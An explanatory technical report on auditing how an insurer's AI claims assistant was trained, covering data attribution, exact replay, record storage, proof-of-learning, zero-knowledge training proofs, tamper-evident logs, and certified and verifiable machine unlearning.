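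To compare the cases, the researchers trained one student on the top-ranked tenth of the data and another on the bottom tenth. They divided the difference between the two students by the full effect of training, so a score of 1 means the two differ as much as full training makes a student differ from the original model. When EK-FAC ranked single tokens, the score was between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine cases. When it ranked whole lists, the score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine, so an insurer that deletes whole files would be in a weaker position than one that deletes single tokens.

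A different approach usually found the responsible tokens more reliably. It uses several teachers, each with a different favourite animal, and looks for the few places where they would have written different numbers. This requires knowing roughly which trait to look for. An auditor of the claims assistant knows this and could compare the drafts with those of an assistant that never trained on A, but an auditor looking for unknown habits has no such comparison.

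Looking inside the model also helps little. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no trace of the animal in the model's internal activity while it processed the number lists. The gradients contained a weak trace in Gemma and a less clear one in Llama. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. Its new tests used preferences for animals, so it is unknown whether the method would catch a habit of making low offers.

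### What could an auditor say about the claims assistant?

Suppose the insurer kept S_0, its training files and its settings. The auditor can then compare the average gap in offers between differently trained versions. Because the insurer only fine-tuned the model, retraining is affordable, and it is more reliable than any of the estimates. The auditor needs five variants:

- the full sequence
- the sequence without A and without its attempted removal
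- the sequence with A but without the attempted removal
- the sequence without B
- the sequence without C

If random seeds again make the gap vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, eight runs of each variant are enough to measure every difference to within about 4 points. The resulting 40 runs, at six hours each, would take one machine ten days.

Suppose the gap averages 9 points for the full sequence and 2 points without A and its removal. The auditor can then say, with about 95% confidence, that A and the failed attempt to remove it widened the gap by 3 to 11 points in assistants trained this way. The third variant shows whether the removal attempt itself widened the gap.

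This figure could be too low, because the runs without A replay the recorded corrections in B. The auditor can first read the corrected offers in B to check whether they are lower for claimants without lawyers. If they are, the auditor has found a route the habit could have taken. If they are not, the habit may still have passed through the wording. The only direct test then is to have staff correct new drafts, though a sample may be enough to reveal a large effect.

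The auditor could use MAGIC to find the responsible files within A, then check the result by retraining. MAGIC would take as much compute as three to five more runs, and it would work only if the training was smooth and the insurer still has the files. The auditor could also replay the original run without A, using the same random choices, to see what the assistant would have offered the woman with the flooded kitchen. One replay takes little compute, but small accidents of training could account for part of the difference between the two offers, so it supports a weaker claim than the averages do.

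If the gap is about the same in all five variants, the habit probably came with the model the insurer bought. The auditor should then test S_0 itself, and would need the developer's help to trace the habit further.

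## What records would let an auditor replay the changes?

Replay uses the same records as the retraining runs in the claims assistant's case, which are S_0, the training files and the settings. The auditor repeats an update exactly as the insurer recorded it and checks whether the result matches the state the insurer released. If it does, the auditor has confirmed the lineage for that update. If it doesn't, the record is wrong or incomplete, or the auditor's computer did the same arithmetic slightly differently.

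An update has the form S_t = U_t(S_{t−1}, D_t, r_t), and the auditor needs everything on the right-hand side.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The auditor has nothing to apply the update to |
| Optimiser state | Common optimisers scale each step by averages of earlier gradients, so the first steps have the wrong size |
| Exact data, in the same order and batches | The same files in another order generally produce a different model |
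| Code and settings | A different step size, reward rule or data filter gives a different update |
| Random seeds and the method of generating random numbers | The same seed can produce different numbers on different chips |
| Hardware and software versions | Rounding errors differ |

Data order can be hard to reproduce. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that ordinary training software changes the order when the number of processors changes. Their software derives the order only from the seed and the list of files, and calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

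Systems that learn from use also need records of data that nobody can regenerate. For Tab, these include the suggestions it showed and how programmers responded. For an agent such as Composer, the operator should also save the model's own attempts and the probabilities it gave them. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs that generate text and programs that train on it often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words.

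### Why the same sum gives different answers

Computers round after almost every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, split long sums across thousands of units and combine the parts. The order in which the parts are combined can depend on the number of GPUs, which unit finishes first, and which of several methods the software selects. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), nothing guarantees that two types of GPU will use the same method, and successive generations of NVIDIA chips also differ in their internal precision.

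In the one-number model, each later step would halve such an error, but neural networks can amplify it. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a very different final model. The number format matters too. When Rhyner and colleagues spread a model over four GPUs instead of two, some of its word predictions changed, and 18 times as many changed in a compact 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one.

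An operator who replays updates on its own machines can avoid most of this with little loss of speed. Many training programs have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of the sums. Rhyner and colleagues list one large-scale system, Megatron Core, whose deterministic mode reportedly reduces speed by 2%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. But PyTorch, the most common training software, guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform, so the insurer would have to preserve the software and keep access to the same type of machine.

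An outside auditor may have different hardware from the developer. Gensyn, the company behind OPEN-1B, trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get identical bits. It published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the state after each of about 81,000 steps. No single consumer machine could repeat the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. By the company's own figures, this kind of training cost about five times as much as optimised training.

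CertiSum takes less computing time because it makes the order of addition irrelevant. In the example above, a machine that keeps four digits gets 100.8 either way. CertiSum quickly checks whether the chip can hold a sum without rounding, and recalculates the sum exactly if the check is inconclusive. Over 200 training steps, a model with eight billion parameters came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. At the larger input sizes tested, training steps took 12% to 61% longer. The test was short and the method covers only one 4-bit format, but exact replay across manufacturers no longer has to multiply training time.

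### How much would the insurer have to store?

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Exact replay also requires the optimiser state, which brings the total to about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages. If the insurer updates the assistant ten times a day, it produces 3,650 states a year.

| What the insurer keeps for a year | Storage | How an auditor reaches a given state |
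|---|---|---|
| Weights after every update | 511 TB | Loads it, but cannot continue the training exactly |
| Weights and optimiser state after every update | 3.6 PB | Loads it and can replay the next update |
| One copy of the base model, plus an adapter of 200 million weights and its optimiser state after every update | About 10 TB | Loads both, provided that the base model never changes |
| Weights and optimiser state once a week, plus all training data | 51 TB plus the data | Loads the last weekly state and replays up to 69 updates |

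For the insurer, the data would add little to storage. If each update used 10,000 files of 100 kB, a year's data would come to about 3.7 TB. A product with many users would need far more. Storing Tab's 400 million daily requests, at 10 kB each, would take about 1.5 PB a year.

The weekly option works only with exact arithmetic. Otherwise, small errors can build up over 69 updates and leave the auditor with a slightly different model from the one that made the decision. The auditor can check for this if the insurer keeps a hash of every state. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. At 32 bytes each, a year's hashes would take up about 117 kB.

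*SciCheck* (2026) saves more space by recording one combined hash for all the checkpoints in each pass through the data, then keeping only the stretches that a checker selects. This works well for a check made soon after training, but less well for the woman with the flooded kitchen, because her complaint may concern a stretch that nobody selected.

### Recomputing parts of a log

An auditor who cannot afford to replay everything can replay a sample. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure.

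1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and logs the settings, which examples went into each step, and hashes of those examples.
2. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from. They must be random, or have a proof of their own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data, where a crude fake is most likely to show.
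5. For each selected move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps, and measures the distance to the later checkpoint in the log.
6. If every distance is below a threshold δ, the verifier accepts the log.

The threshold δ allows for rounding differences between machines, but it also lets small undeclared changes pass. Suppose the log of the one-number model shows 2 before B and 5 after it. The verifier starts from 2, gets 5.001, and accepts the log because δ is 0.01. The log would still pass if the insurer had secretly changed the number to 5.008. Later steps barely shrink such a change where the loss hardly curves, so a hundred of these changes could add up to nearly a hundred times the threshold. Exact replay catches these changes because the verifier can set δ to zero.

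*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a passed check as evidence that a step is plausible. It argues that a log cannot prove that particular records were not used, since different data can produce the same model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *SciCheck* report that later researchers have shown that dishonest trainers can make false logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires.

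Even an honest insurer has a problem with the third step. It bought its starting model, and unless the developer supplies a proof for that model, the verified history begins at S_0.

### Proving which data went in

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test in 2023. As Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses*, it relies on the fact that language models tend to fit text unusually well for a while after seeing it. A checkpoint should show this effect for the data that the trainer claims to have just used. The test is fairly fast, but it is poor at detecting undeclared data, which would be the files that matter for the claims assistant. The declared data show the effect whether or not the trainer also used other data.

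After every update, Liu and Sharma's system records hashes of the data and the optimiser state, along with a compressed summary of the weights. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. A trainer who alters only a few weights will almost certainly change the summary. An alteration that leaves the summary intact has to affect many weights, which makes it easier to catch by replay.

If an auditor replays each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of *m* falsified updates is 1 − 0.99^m. That is 95% for 300 falsified updates but only 1% for a single one. Random checks are therefore good at detecting a large amount of undeclared data spread over a long run. An auditor who suspects a particular episode should replay all of it.

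The system lengthened training by at most 19% on a two-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs. An auditor can use the record to check whether a given text was in the training data, although a hash will not match a reworded version. The record depends on a small signing program that runs on the trainer's computer. The fast version protects this program by scrambling its code, and the guarantee assumes that the trainer cannot change or imitate the program.

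### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof needs no such program and reveals neither the model nor the data. The trainer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to specific weights and data without revealing them. The trainer then writes the training step as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

Much of the work in a neural network consists of long sums, and a protocol called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in *n* short rounds, without going through every equation. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer replies with a simple polynomial that must agree with its earlier replies. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and the verifier would almost certainly catch a false total.

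Producing the proof is the most demanding part, because the trainer has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one adapter-training step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and that this fits on one 80 GB chip only because the software works through the layers one at a time.

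In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. The largest models with proven training steps in Xia and colleagues' survey have 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA, the system that proved those steps, trains only a LoRA adapter. It takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, one GPU would take about three days to prove an update of 1,000 steps, and 29 years to prove a year of ten such updates a day.

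Proving a fact about the finished model takes much less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how the committed model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered, regardless of how long training had lasted. This method would suit an insurer that has used up its old test questions, because the insurer cannot adjust its assistant to questions it has not seen. The proof does not show how the model came to behave as it does.

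*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related scheme called ZkAudit. The developer commits to the training data and the model's weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions.

### A log that nobody altered may still be incomplete

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect changes to old entries. The usual method is a chain of hashes:

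h_t = hash(h_{t−1}, record of update *t*)

If the insurer rewrites the entry for A, its hash and all later hashes change. The insurer could recalculate the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone it does not control.

A complete log contains every update. The chain doesn't ensure this, because an engineer can change the assistant without making an entry. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that the information behind an automated compliance check must cover everything relevant, be up to date, and be verifiable if it comes from an untrusted source. A log can be tamper-evident and satisfy a legal duty to keep records without being complete or current.

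The auditor can find some gaps by comparing the log with the running system. If the hash of the deployed state matches no logged state, somebody made an unrecorded change. If replaying the logged update from S_2 does not produce S_3, the log is missing something between them. These checks work only if the hash covers the whole system state, including prompts, filters and stored memory, and if each decision record identifies the state that produced it. The auditor also has to make the comparison on the machines that serve customers. Marino and Lane acknowledge that confirming remotely what those machines are running remains an open problem.

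Some omissions leave no gap in the chain of records. For example, the log of the released version can be accurate and unbroken even if it omits the candidates that failed the insurer's tests.

### Keeping data for replay and deleting them

To replay A, the auditor needs the doctors' letters, which the insurer had no right to use and should delete. S_1 and S_2 both learned from the letters and might reproduce parts of them. If the insurer deletes S_1 as well, nobody can replay B, which starts from S_1.

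Hashes solve only a small part of the problem. Jia and colleagues let a trainer publish hashes of private data and reveal the data only when a verifier asks, but the trainer has to keep a copy until then. After a deletion, a hash helps only if someone else still has the letter, such as a patient who could use her own copy to show that it was part of A. Hashes of short records can also reveal their contents. If a record consists of one of ten million policy numbers and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes, a computer can try all ten billion combinations within hours. Mixing a long random number into each hash prevents this, but once the insurer destroys that number, the patient can no longer check her copy against the hash.

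**Sealed storage** means encrypting the letters and giving the key to an independent custodian, who releases it only for an audit. This limits who can read the letters, but it does not fulfill a patient's request to delete them, because they still exist. Its main advantage is that destroying the key later makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups.

**Expiry** means keeping all training data for a fixed time, perhaps six months, and then deleting it. The insurer could replay recent updates, which are the most likely to be disputed. But a patient would have to wait up to six months for her data to be deleted, and nobody could replay an update whose effects were discovered after a year.

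A better arrangement is to check the update before deleting anything. An independent auditor replays A while the letters still exist, signs a statement that A turned S_0 into S_1, and watches the insurer delete the letters. Later auditors then have to trust the first one. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because anyone could check it without the letters. Spending three days of GPU time on a proof is too much for each of 3,650 updates but reasonable for the few that contain medical records, at least if the model is no larger than those proven so far. The insurer also has to finish any attribution to individual letters before it deletes them.

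## Can the removal of training data be guaranteed and checked?

A patient whose letter the insurer used without permission may ask how anyone can know that the assistant no longer depends on it. A guarantee is a mathematical argument that a procedure removes the letter's influence if the insurer carries it out as described. A check is a test that somebody outside the company can apply afterwards. The patient needs both, because a guarantee doesn't show that the insurer followed the procedure, and a model might pass the check while still depending on her letter.

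### Retraining on part of the data

The simplest way for the insurer to guarantee removal is to go back to S_0 and train it on everything except the letters, which researchers call exact unlearning. The new assistant cannot have learned from the letters unless copies of them remain elsewhere in the training files. Such copies are easy to overlook. For example, the drafts behind the corrections in B may repeat whole sentences from the letters.

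Retraining after every request soon takes a lot of computation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes a less demanding version proposed by Bourtoule and colleagues, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

1. The operator divides the training data into separate shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, so that no model sees another shard's data.
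3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each slice.
4. It combines the models' answers, for instance by a majority vote.

To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last checkpoint before the record's slice was used. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 files in ten shards. Deleting one file means retraining on at most 1,000 files instead of 10,000. If each shard has ten slices and training goes through them once, the operator repeats 5.5 slices on average, or 550 files.

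The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If *k* files to be deleted are spread at random, they affect 10 · (1 − 0.9^k) shards on average. Ten requests affect 6.5 shards and 30 affect 9.6, so with 30 requests the insurer might as well retrain everything. It could put all the doctors' letters in one shard, but the other nine models would learn nothing from them.

SISA has other drawbacks. Each model learns from only a tenth of the data, and all ten models must process every claim. Xue and colleagues list later versions that replace the separate models with small adapters on a shared base model. This would suit the insurer, but the guarantee would not cover anything the base model had already learned.

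Learning from use also breaks the isolation between shards. Suppose all ten models contribute to each draft. A letter in shard 3 can influence a draft, and the staff's correction of that draft may end up in shard 7. When the insurer later deletes the letter, it retrains the model for shard 3 but not the model for shard 7. The result matches a retrained reference model only if the reference model also trains on the recorded corrections.

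For some simple models, exact deletion takes almost no computation. If a model predicts the average payout from 1,000 claims totalling £2 million, the insurer can remove a £5,000 claim by subtracting it from the total and dividing by 999. The average falls from £2,000 to about £1,997, exactly as if the claim had never been included. Xue and colleagues credit Cao with extending this idea to learning algorithms that depend on a small number of sums. Training a neural network cannot be reduced to a few sums, because each step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

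### A guarantee of being close

Certified unlearning accepts a result that is statistically close to retraining. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so each procedure can produce many different models. Let O be any set of possible models, such as all those that would repeat a sentence from a certain letter. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every such set,

Pr(unlearned model is in O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model is in O) + δ

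and the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how far the probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ allows for a small additional difference.

Suppose ε is 0.5, which makes e^ε about 1.65, and δ is one in 100,000. If retraining has a 1% chance of producing a model that repeats the sentence, unlearning has at most about a 1.65% chance of doing so. Leaving δ aside, an expert given one of the two models at random can be at most 62% sure that it is the unlearned one. If ε is 5, e^ε is about 148, and the limit on unlearning's chance rises from 1.65% to over 100%. The patient can therefore learn almost nothing from a certificate that omits ε and δ.

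The usual way to obtain a certificate is to get close to the retrained model and hide the remaining difference with random noise. If the distance between the two sets of weights is at most γ, the operator adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of

σ = γ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With the values above, σ is about 9.7γ. The one-number model ends at 5 with A and at 4 without it, so the gap is 1 and the noise would have a standard deviation of 9.7, which would make the number useless. If the insurer could reduce the gap to 0.01, the standard deviation would need to be only about 0.1. The operator also has to prove an upper limit on the gap, because it cannot measure the gap without doing the retraining it wants to avoid.

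### Requests that react to the model

Guarantees of this kind often assume that deletion requests do not depend on the random choices made in training. People who can see the model may break this assumption.

Suppose a company using SISA assigns 1,000 letters to ten shards at random and shows customers the ten models' separate answers. A campaigner works out which letters the first model was trained on, and everyone mentioned in them asks for deletion. After the company complies, the first shard is empty and the other nine hold about 100 letters each. If the company had retrained from scratch on the remaining 900 letters, it would have spread them over all ten shards, and almost certainly none would have been empty. The nine remaining models contain nothing from the deleted letters, but the empty shard makes the whole system easy to tell apart from a retrained one and shows that data was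 removed.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues studied this problem in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). Deletion requests that react to the model are normal in a deployed product, since many people will ask for deletion because a model has just repeated something about them. The company in the example could reduce the problem by hiding the separate answers, or remove it by drawing new shards and retraining everything.

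### Certificates for a model that keeps learning

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) develops a theory of certified unlearning for models that learn one task after another. The operator keeps training an internal model and publishes a copy with noise added to its weights. After every task and every deletion, the published model must be (ε, δ)-close to the one that the same training and the same kind of noise would have produced from the remaining tasks.

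In each training episode, the internal model minimises

(average error on the new data) + (λ/2) · (squared distance from the previous weights)

The second term limits forgetting by keeping the weights near their old values. If the error is half the squared distance to the target and λ is 1, the minimum is halfway between the old number and the target, so the one-number model follows this rule exactly.

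The first of their two methods relies on natural forgetting. The operator leaves the internal model alone and adds enough noise to cover whatever remains of the deleted task. If each later episode shrinks an old effect at least by the factor ρ, the remaining gap is at most

γ = (L/λ) · ρ^(number of kept episodes since the deleted one)

where L is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere the weights might go. The method needs no stored records, but it works badly for recent tasks. It can also greatly overestimate the gap. In the one-number model, the theory requires a region centred on the starting point, 0, that includes B's target of 8. At the far end of that region, the slope towards the target is 16. With ρ at 0.5, the formula gives a gap of 8 after one later episode, although the true gap is 1. The insurer would have to add eight times as much noise as it really needs.

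The second method corrects the internal model first. During training, the operator stores how each episode changed the weights, along with the curvature of the loss (the Hessian H). To delete an episode, the operator takes its stored change, multiplies it by λ/(H + λ) once for every kept episode that followed, and subtracts the result from the weights. This uses unrolling, the attribution method, to correct the model. A moved the number by +2 and B halved that effect, so deleting A takes a correction of −1, which moves the model from 5 to 4 and exactly matches the retrained reference.

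Some orders of deletion need more care. Suppose the insurer corrects for A, trains on C with its target of 16, and then has to delete B as well. The number is now 10, but training on C alone would have given 8. B's stored change was +3, which C halved, so the obvious correction of −1.5 gives 8.5. The extra 0.5 remains because the earlier correction for A assumed that B had halved A's effect. Without B, only C would have halved it. Hu and colleagues' formula recalculates the old corrections and subtracts the remaining 0.5.

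The tests used CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks. A pre-trained image network supplied the features, and only a small classifier on top of it, with about 420,000 weights, learned the tasks. The table gives the final results for one sequence of deletions. The diagonal approximation stores one curvature value per weight, while Gauss–Newton keeps more detail.

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory | Distance from retrained weights |
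|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 0.9 GB | 0 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 s | 1.0 GB | 0.084 |
| Correction, diagonal | 284 s | 1.1 GB | 0.009 |
| Correction, Gauss–Newton | 269 s | 5.7 GB | 0.009 |
| Gauss–Newton, discarding older records | 265 s | 2.2 GB | 0.046 |

In another comparison with the Gauss–Newton approximation, deleting the same tasks in an unfavorable order roughly doubled the final error. The proved limits were also loose, at about six times the measured gaps for the two correction methods. Even so, the corrected models stayed close in accuracy to retrained models after noise was added, whereas natural forgetting lost much more accuracy because its gap was overestimated.

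### What the certificate leaves out

The proof assumes that each episode ends exactly at the minimum of its objective and that the weights stay within a limited region. It also requires limits on the slope and curvature of the loss throughout that region. Operators of a real network have to estimate these limits, and if an estimate is too low, they may add too little noise for the certificate to hold.

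The theory covers networks whose loss curves downwards in some directions, provided that λ is large enough, but its guarantee can become useless for these networks. The factor ρ equals λ/(λ + μ), where μ is the lowest curvature. If μ is −0.5 and λ is 1, ρ is 2, so each later episode may double the effect of the deleted one. After ten later episodes, the operator has to allow for a gap about a thousand times as large.

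Even when the loss is well behaved, keeping old knowledge conflicts with removing it. With a curvature of 1 and λ at 1, each new episode halves an old effect, so 0.1% of it remains after ten episodes. With λ at 9, 35% remains. The same penalty preserves both the tasks that the insurer wants to keep and the one that it will later have to delete. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the sum of the harm from imperfect continual learning and the harm from unlearning. The λ that minimises one harm may be wrong for the other.

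The basic guarantee covers only the published model. Under natural forgetting, the internal model keeps everything it learned from the deleted data. The correction method also has to keep the weight changes of deleted tasks in case a later request makes it recalculate them. Discarding older records solves part of this problem but makes the error about five times as large, as the table shows.

Hu and colleagues also offer a stronger version of natural forgetting, in which the operator discards the clean internal model and continues training from the noisy one, so noise accumulates with every request. Their formula multiplies the required noise by about 26 million for each further request, for a classifier of the size they tested with ε at 0.5, δ at one in 100,000, 30 tasks and a 5% chance that the limit fails. In theory the operator can publish such a model, but the noise would make it unusable.

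The definition also covers each release separately, with the data and deletion requests fixed in advance. A customer who saves ten releases can compare ten noisy copies, and in the worst case their ε values add up, so ten releases at 0.5 could amount to an ε of 5. As with SISA, the retrained model used for comparison learns from the recorded corrections.

A simpler practical obstacle for the insurer is that its assistant is a language model, while the proof applies to one basic form of continual learning. Hu and colleagues leave methods that replay old examples to future work.

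### Why the weights cannot prove absence

Suppose the insurer hands over its new assistant's weights and claims it trained them without the letters. Thudi and colleagues showed why an auditor cannot confirm this from the weights alone.

A training step usually follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-number model, a batch with targets 3 and 5 moves the number as far as a batch with two targets of 4. If the insurer trained on the first batch and must now delete the example with target 3, it can rewrite the log to show the second. The recorded states stay the same, and the logged steps are now a valid way to reach the model without the deleted example. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. On standard models and datasets, they found substitute batches by sampling many and choosing the one whose update came closest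 to the original.

If the standard for unlearning is only that training without the forget set (the data to be removed) could have produced the model's weights, an operator may already meet it by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a claim about a procedure. The operator has to use a procedure that removes the data's influence and give auditors evidence that it ran that procedure.

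Certified unlearning is consistent with this conclusion. Its ε and δ describe how two procedures differ across all the models each might produce, so no single published model can confirm them. An auditor would have to check how the insurer calculated γ and whether it drew the noise honestly.

Later developments in record-keeping make forging less of a practical concern. The forgeries allowed a small error at each step, but exact replay allows none. A forger would have to find substitutes that reproduce every weight exactly, which is much harder, though still trivial if two records are identical. Hashes deposited at the time of training also prevent an operator from replacing a letter in the log years later. Neither measure stops an operator that logged substitutes from the start.

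The insurer can still claim that it retrained from S_0 on a specified set of files, in a specified order, and that none of them contains the letters. An auditor can test this claim by searching the files and replaying the training. The claim covers only this run, so it doesn't rule out a second assistant, trained on the letters, running on another server.

### What can an outsider test?

Xue and colleagues divide existing checks into those that study a model's behaviour and those that examine its weights or training records. A patient can use only the first kind, because they can send the assistant questions but cannot inspect its weights or records.

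Some behavioural checks require preparation. Before a hospital hands over its letters, it could insert an unusual phrase that is always followed by a particular answer. If the phrase still prompts that answer after the deletion, the data have left a trace. If a model that never saw the letters would give the answer one time in ten, getting it for 20 of 30 questions by chance would be practically impossible. WaterDrum, which Xue and colleagues describe, instead uses a watermark in the wording of the training texts that only the owner of a secret key can detect. Neither check works for letters that nobody marked in advance. Passing a check is also weaker evidence of removal than failing it is of a trace, because the assistant may have lost the mark but still retain a diagnosis from the letters.

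Other checks need no advance preparation and look for traces the deleted data left in the model. A tester can slightly alter the deleted examples and see whether the model still recognises them, try to reconstruct the data from the model's answers, or measure how quickly the model relearns the data. If it relearns a deleted text after a few training steps, it probably still held much of that text.

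The best-known check is membership inference, which estimates whether a given record was in the training data. A model usually predicts texts it trained on slightly better than similar texts it did not train on, so the tester compares the model's error on the record with its errors on records known to be outside the training data. After successful unlearning, the errors on the deleted records should be similar to the errors on those outside records.

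Suppose the test flags 60% of the letters that a model trained on and 40% of those it did not. If there was a 50% chance that a patient's letter was in the training data, a flag raises that to only 60%. The test is far more informative about a group. Out of 1,000 letters, it would flag about 600 if the model had trained on them and about 400 if it had not, and chance would shift either count by only about 15. A regulator could therefore get useful evidence about whether the model trained on the whole set, even though the test provides little evidence about any single letter.

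This works only if the comparison letters match the deleted ones in every other respect. If they are all two years newer and mention new medicines, the test may detect their age instead. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) cites several studies that found membership inference weak and hard to interpret for large language models. Unlearning can also go too far. If the assistant predicts deleted letters worse than letters it has never seen, the insurer has overshot the retrained reference model, and an attacker can use the difference to identify which letters somebody asked to delete.

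Checks on the weights are more reliable, according to Xue and colleagues, but require access to the model or its records. An auditor can verify the calculation behind a certificate or replay the unlearning from a log, as in proof-of-learning. The insurer could combine several kinds of check, but their results may conflict. Xue and colleagues cite work by Jeon and others in which the same model passed one test and failed another, so a provider can choose the test that makes it look best. A dishonest provider can also pass existing checks while keeping the influence of the data it claims to have removed.

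### A statistic for the provider to show

Tiwary and colleagues argue that a provider that honours a removal request should be able to show the user that the model now treats her data differently from everybody else's. They call this difference "auditability", a narrower meaning than the term has elsewhere in the field.

Their statistic compares the original model with the unlearned one on the same answer. For each token, it takes

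log(probability under the original model) − log(probability under the unlearned model)

and averages the results. If the original model gave every token a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives it 0.05, the gap is ln 10, or about 2.3. For retained data the gap should be close to zero. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted example has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is guessing.

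Tiwary and colleagues applied this audit to eleven unlearning methods on two main benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors, and MUSE contains material from news articles and books. Some methods left no clear gap. When a model with eight billion parameters had to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, plain gradient ascent scored 0.62 and a method called CEU scored 0.80. Most of the others were already at or near 1.

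The researchers then added two steps of their own. GapWiden trains a poorly separated model further until the average gap on the deleted answers reaches 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely than before, and holds the gap on retained answers near zero. On its own, this makes the deletion easier for outsiders to notice, so a second step, GapVeil, changes how the system answers:

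1. The original model, which still contains the deleted data, drafts an answer.
2. The system compares how likely the two models find the draft. If the gap is below a threshold, it sends the answer.
3. Otherwise it rejects the draft, bans its content words and asks the original model for another.
4. After three further attempts, it sends the draft with the smallest gap, even if that draft is still above the threshold.

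The table gives averages over the eleven methods, before and after these additions. "Forgetting" is the share of the correct answer's distinctive words that no longer appear, and "retention" is the share that still appears for retained data. "Secrecy" is 1 when an attacker who sees only the answers cannot tell which subjects the provider deleted.

| Test | Forgetting | Retention | Secrecy | Audit score |
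|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, a tenth of the authors | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| MUSE, news | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.99 |
| MUSE, books | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.99 |

According to Tiwary and colleagues, retention fell on news articles because the deleted and retained articles share names, phrases and themes, which causes the system to reject good answers. This matters for the insurer because doctors' letters overlap with the rest of the accident files in the same way.

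### Who computes it, and which model answers?

The audit score is weak evidence for a patient because the provider calculates it. Nobody else holds both models, so she has to trust that the provider compared the right ones and reported the result honestly. The provider also has some freedom in how it measures the score. Tiwary and colleagues calculated four versions of the statistic and reported the best one for each method. The GradDiff method separated the two groups perfectly on one version and scored 0 on another.

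An independent auditor with access to both models could repeat the calculation, but the gap measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, not how close it is to the retrained reference model. Suppose a patient's letter says that she should rest for two weeks. A model retrained without the letter would still assign that sentence a high probability, because many other letters say the same. An insurer that retrained properly could therefore get a low audit score, while one that trained its assistant to avoid the exact wording would get a very high one. GapWiden trains directly on the quantity that the audit measures, so a high score afterwards mainly confirms that this training worked.

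GapVeil has a more basic problem because the original model still generates the answers and the unlearned model only filters them. The provider therefore has to keep running a model whose weights still contain the data it was asked to delete. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtained the weights might use the differences between the two models to extract that data, so they consider the method unsuitable for openly published models.

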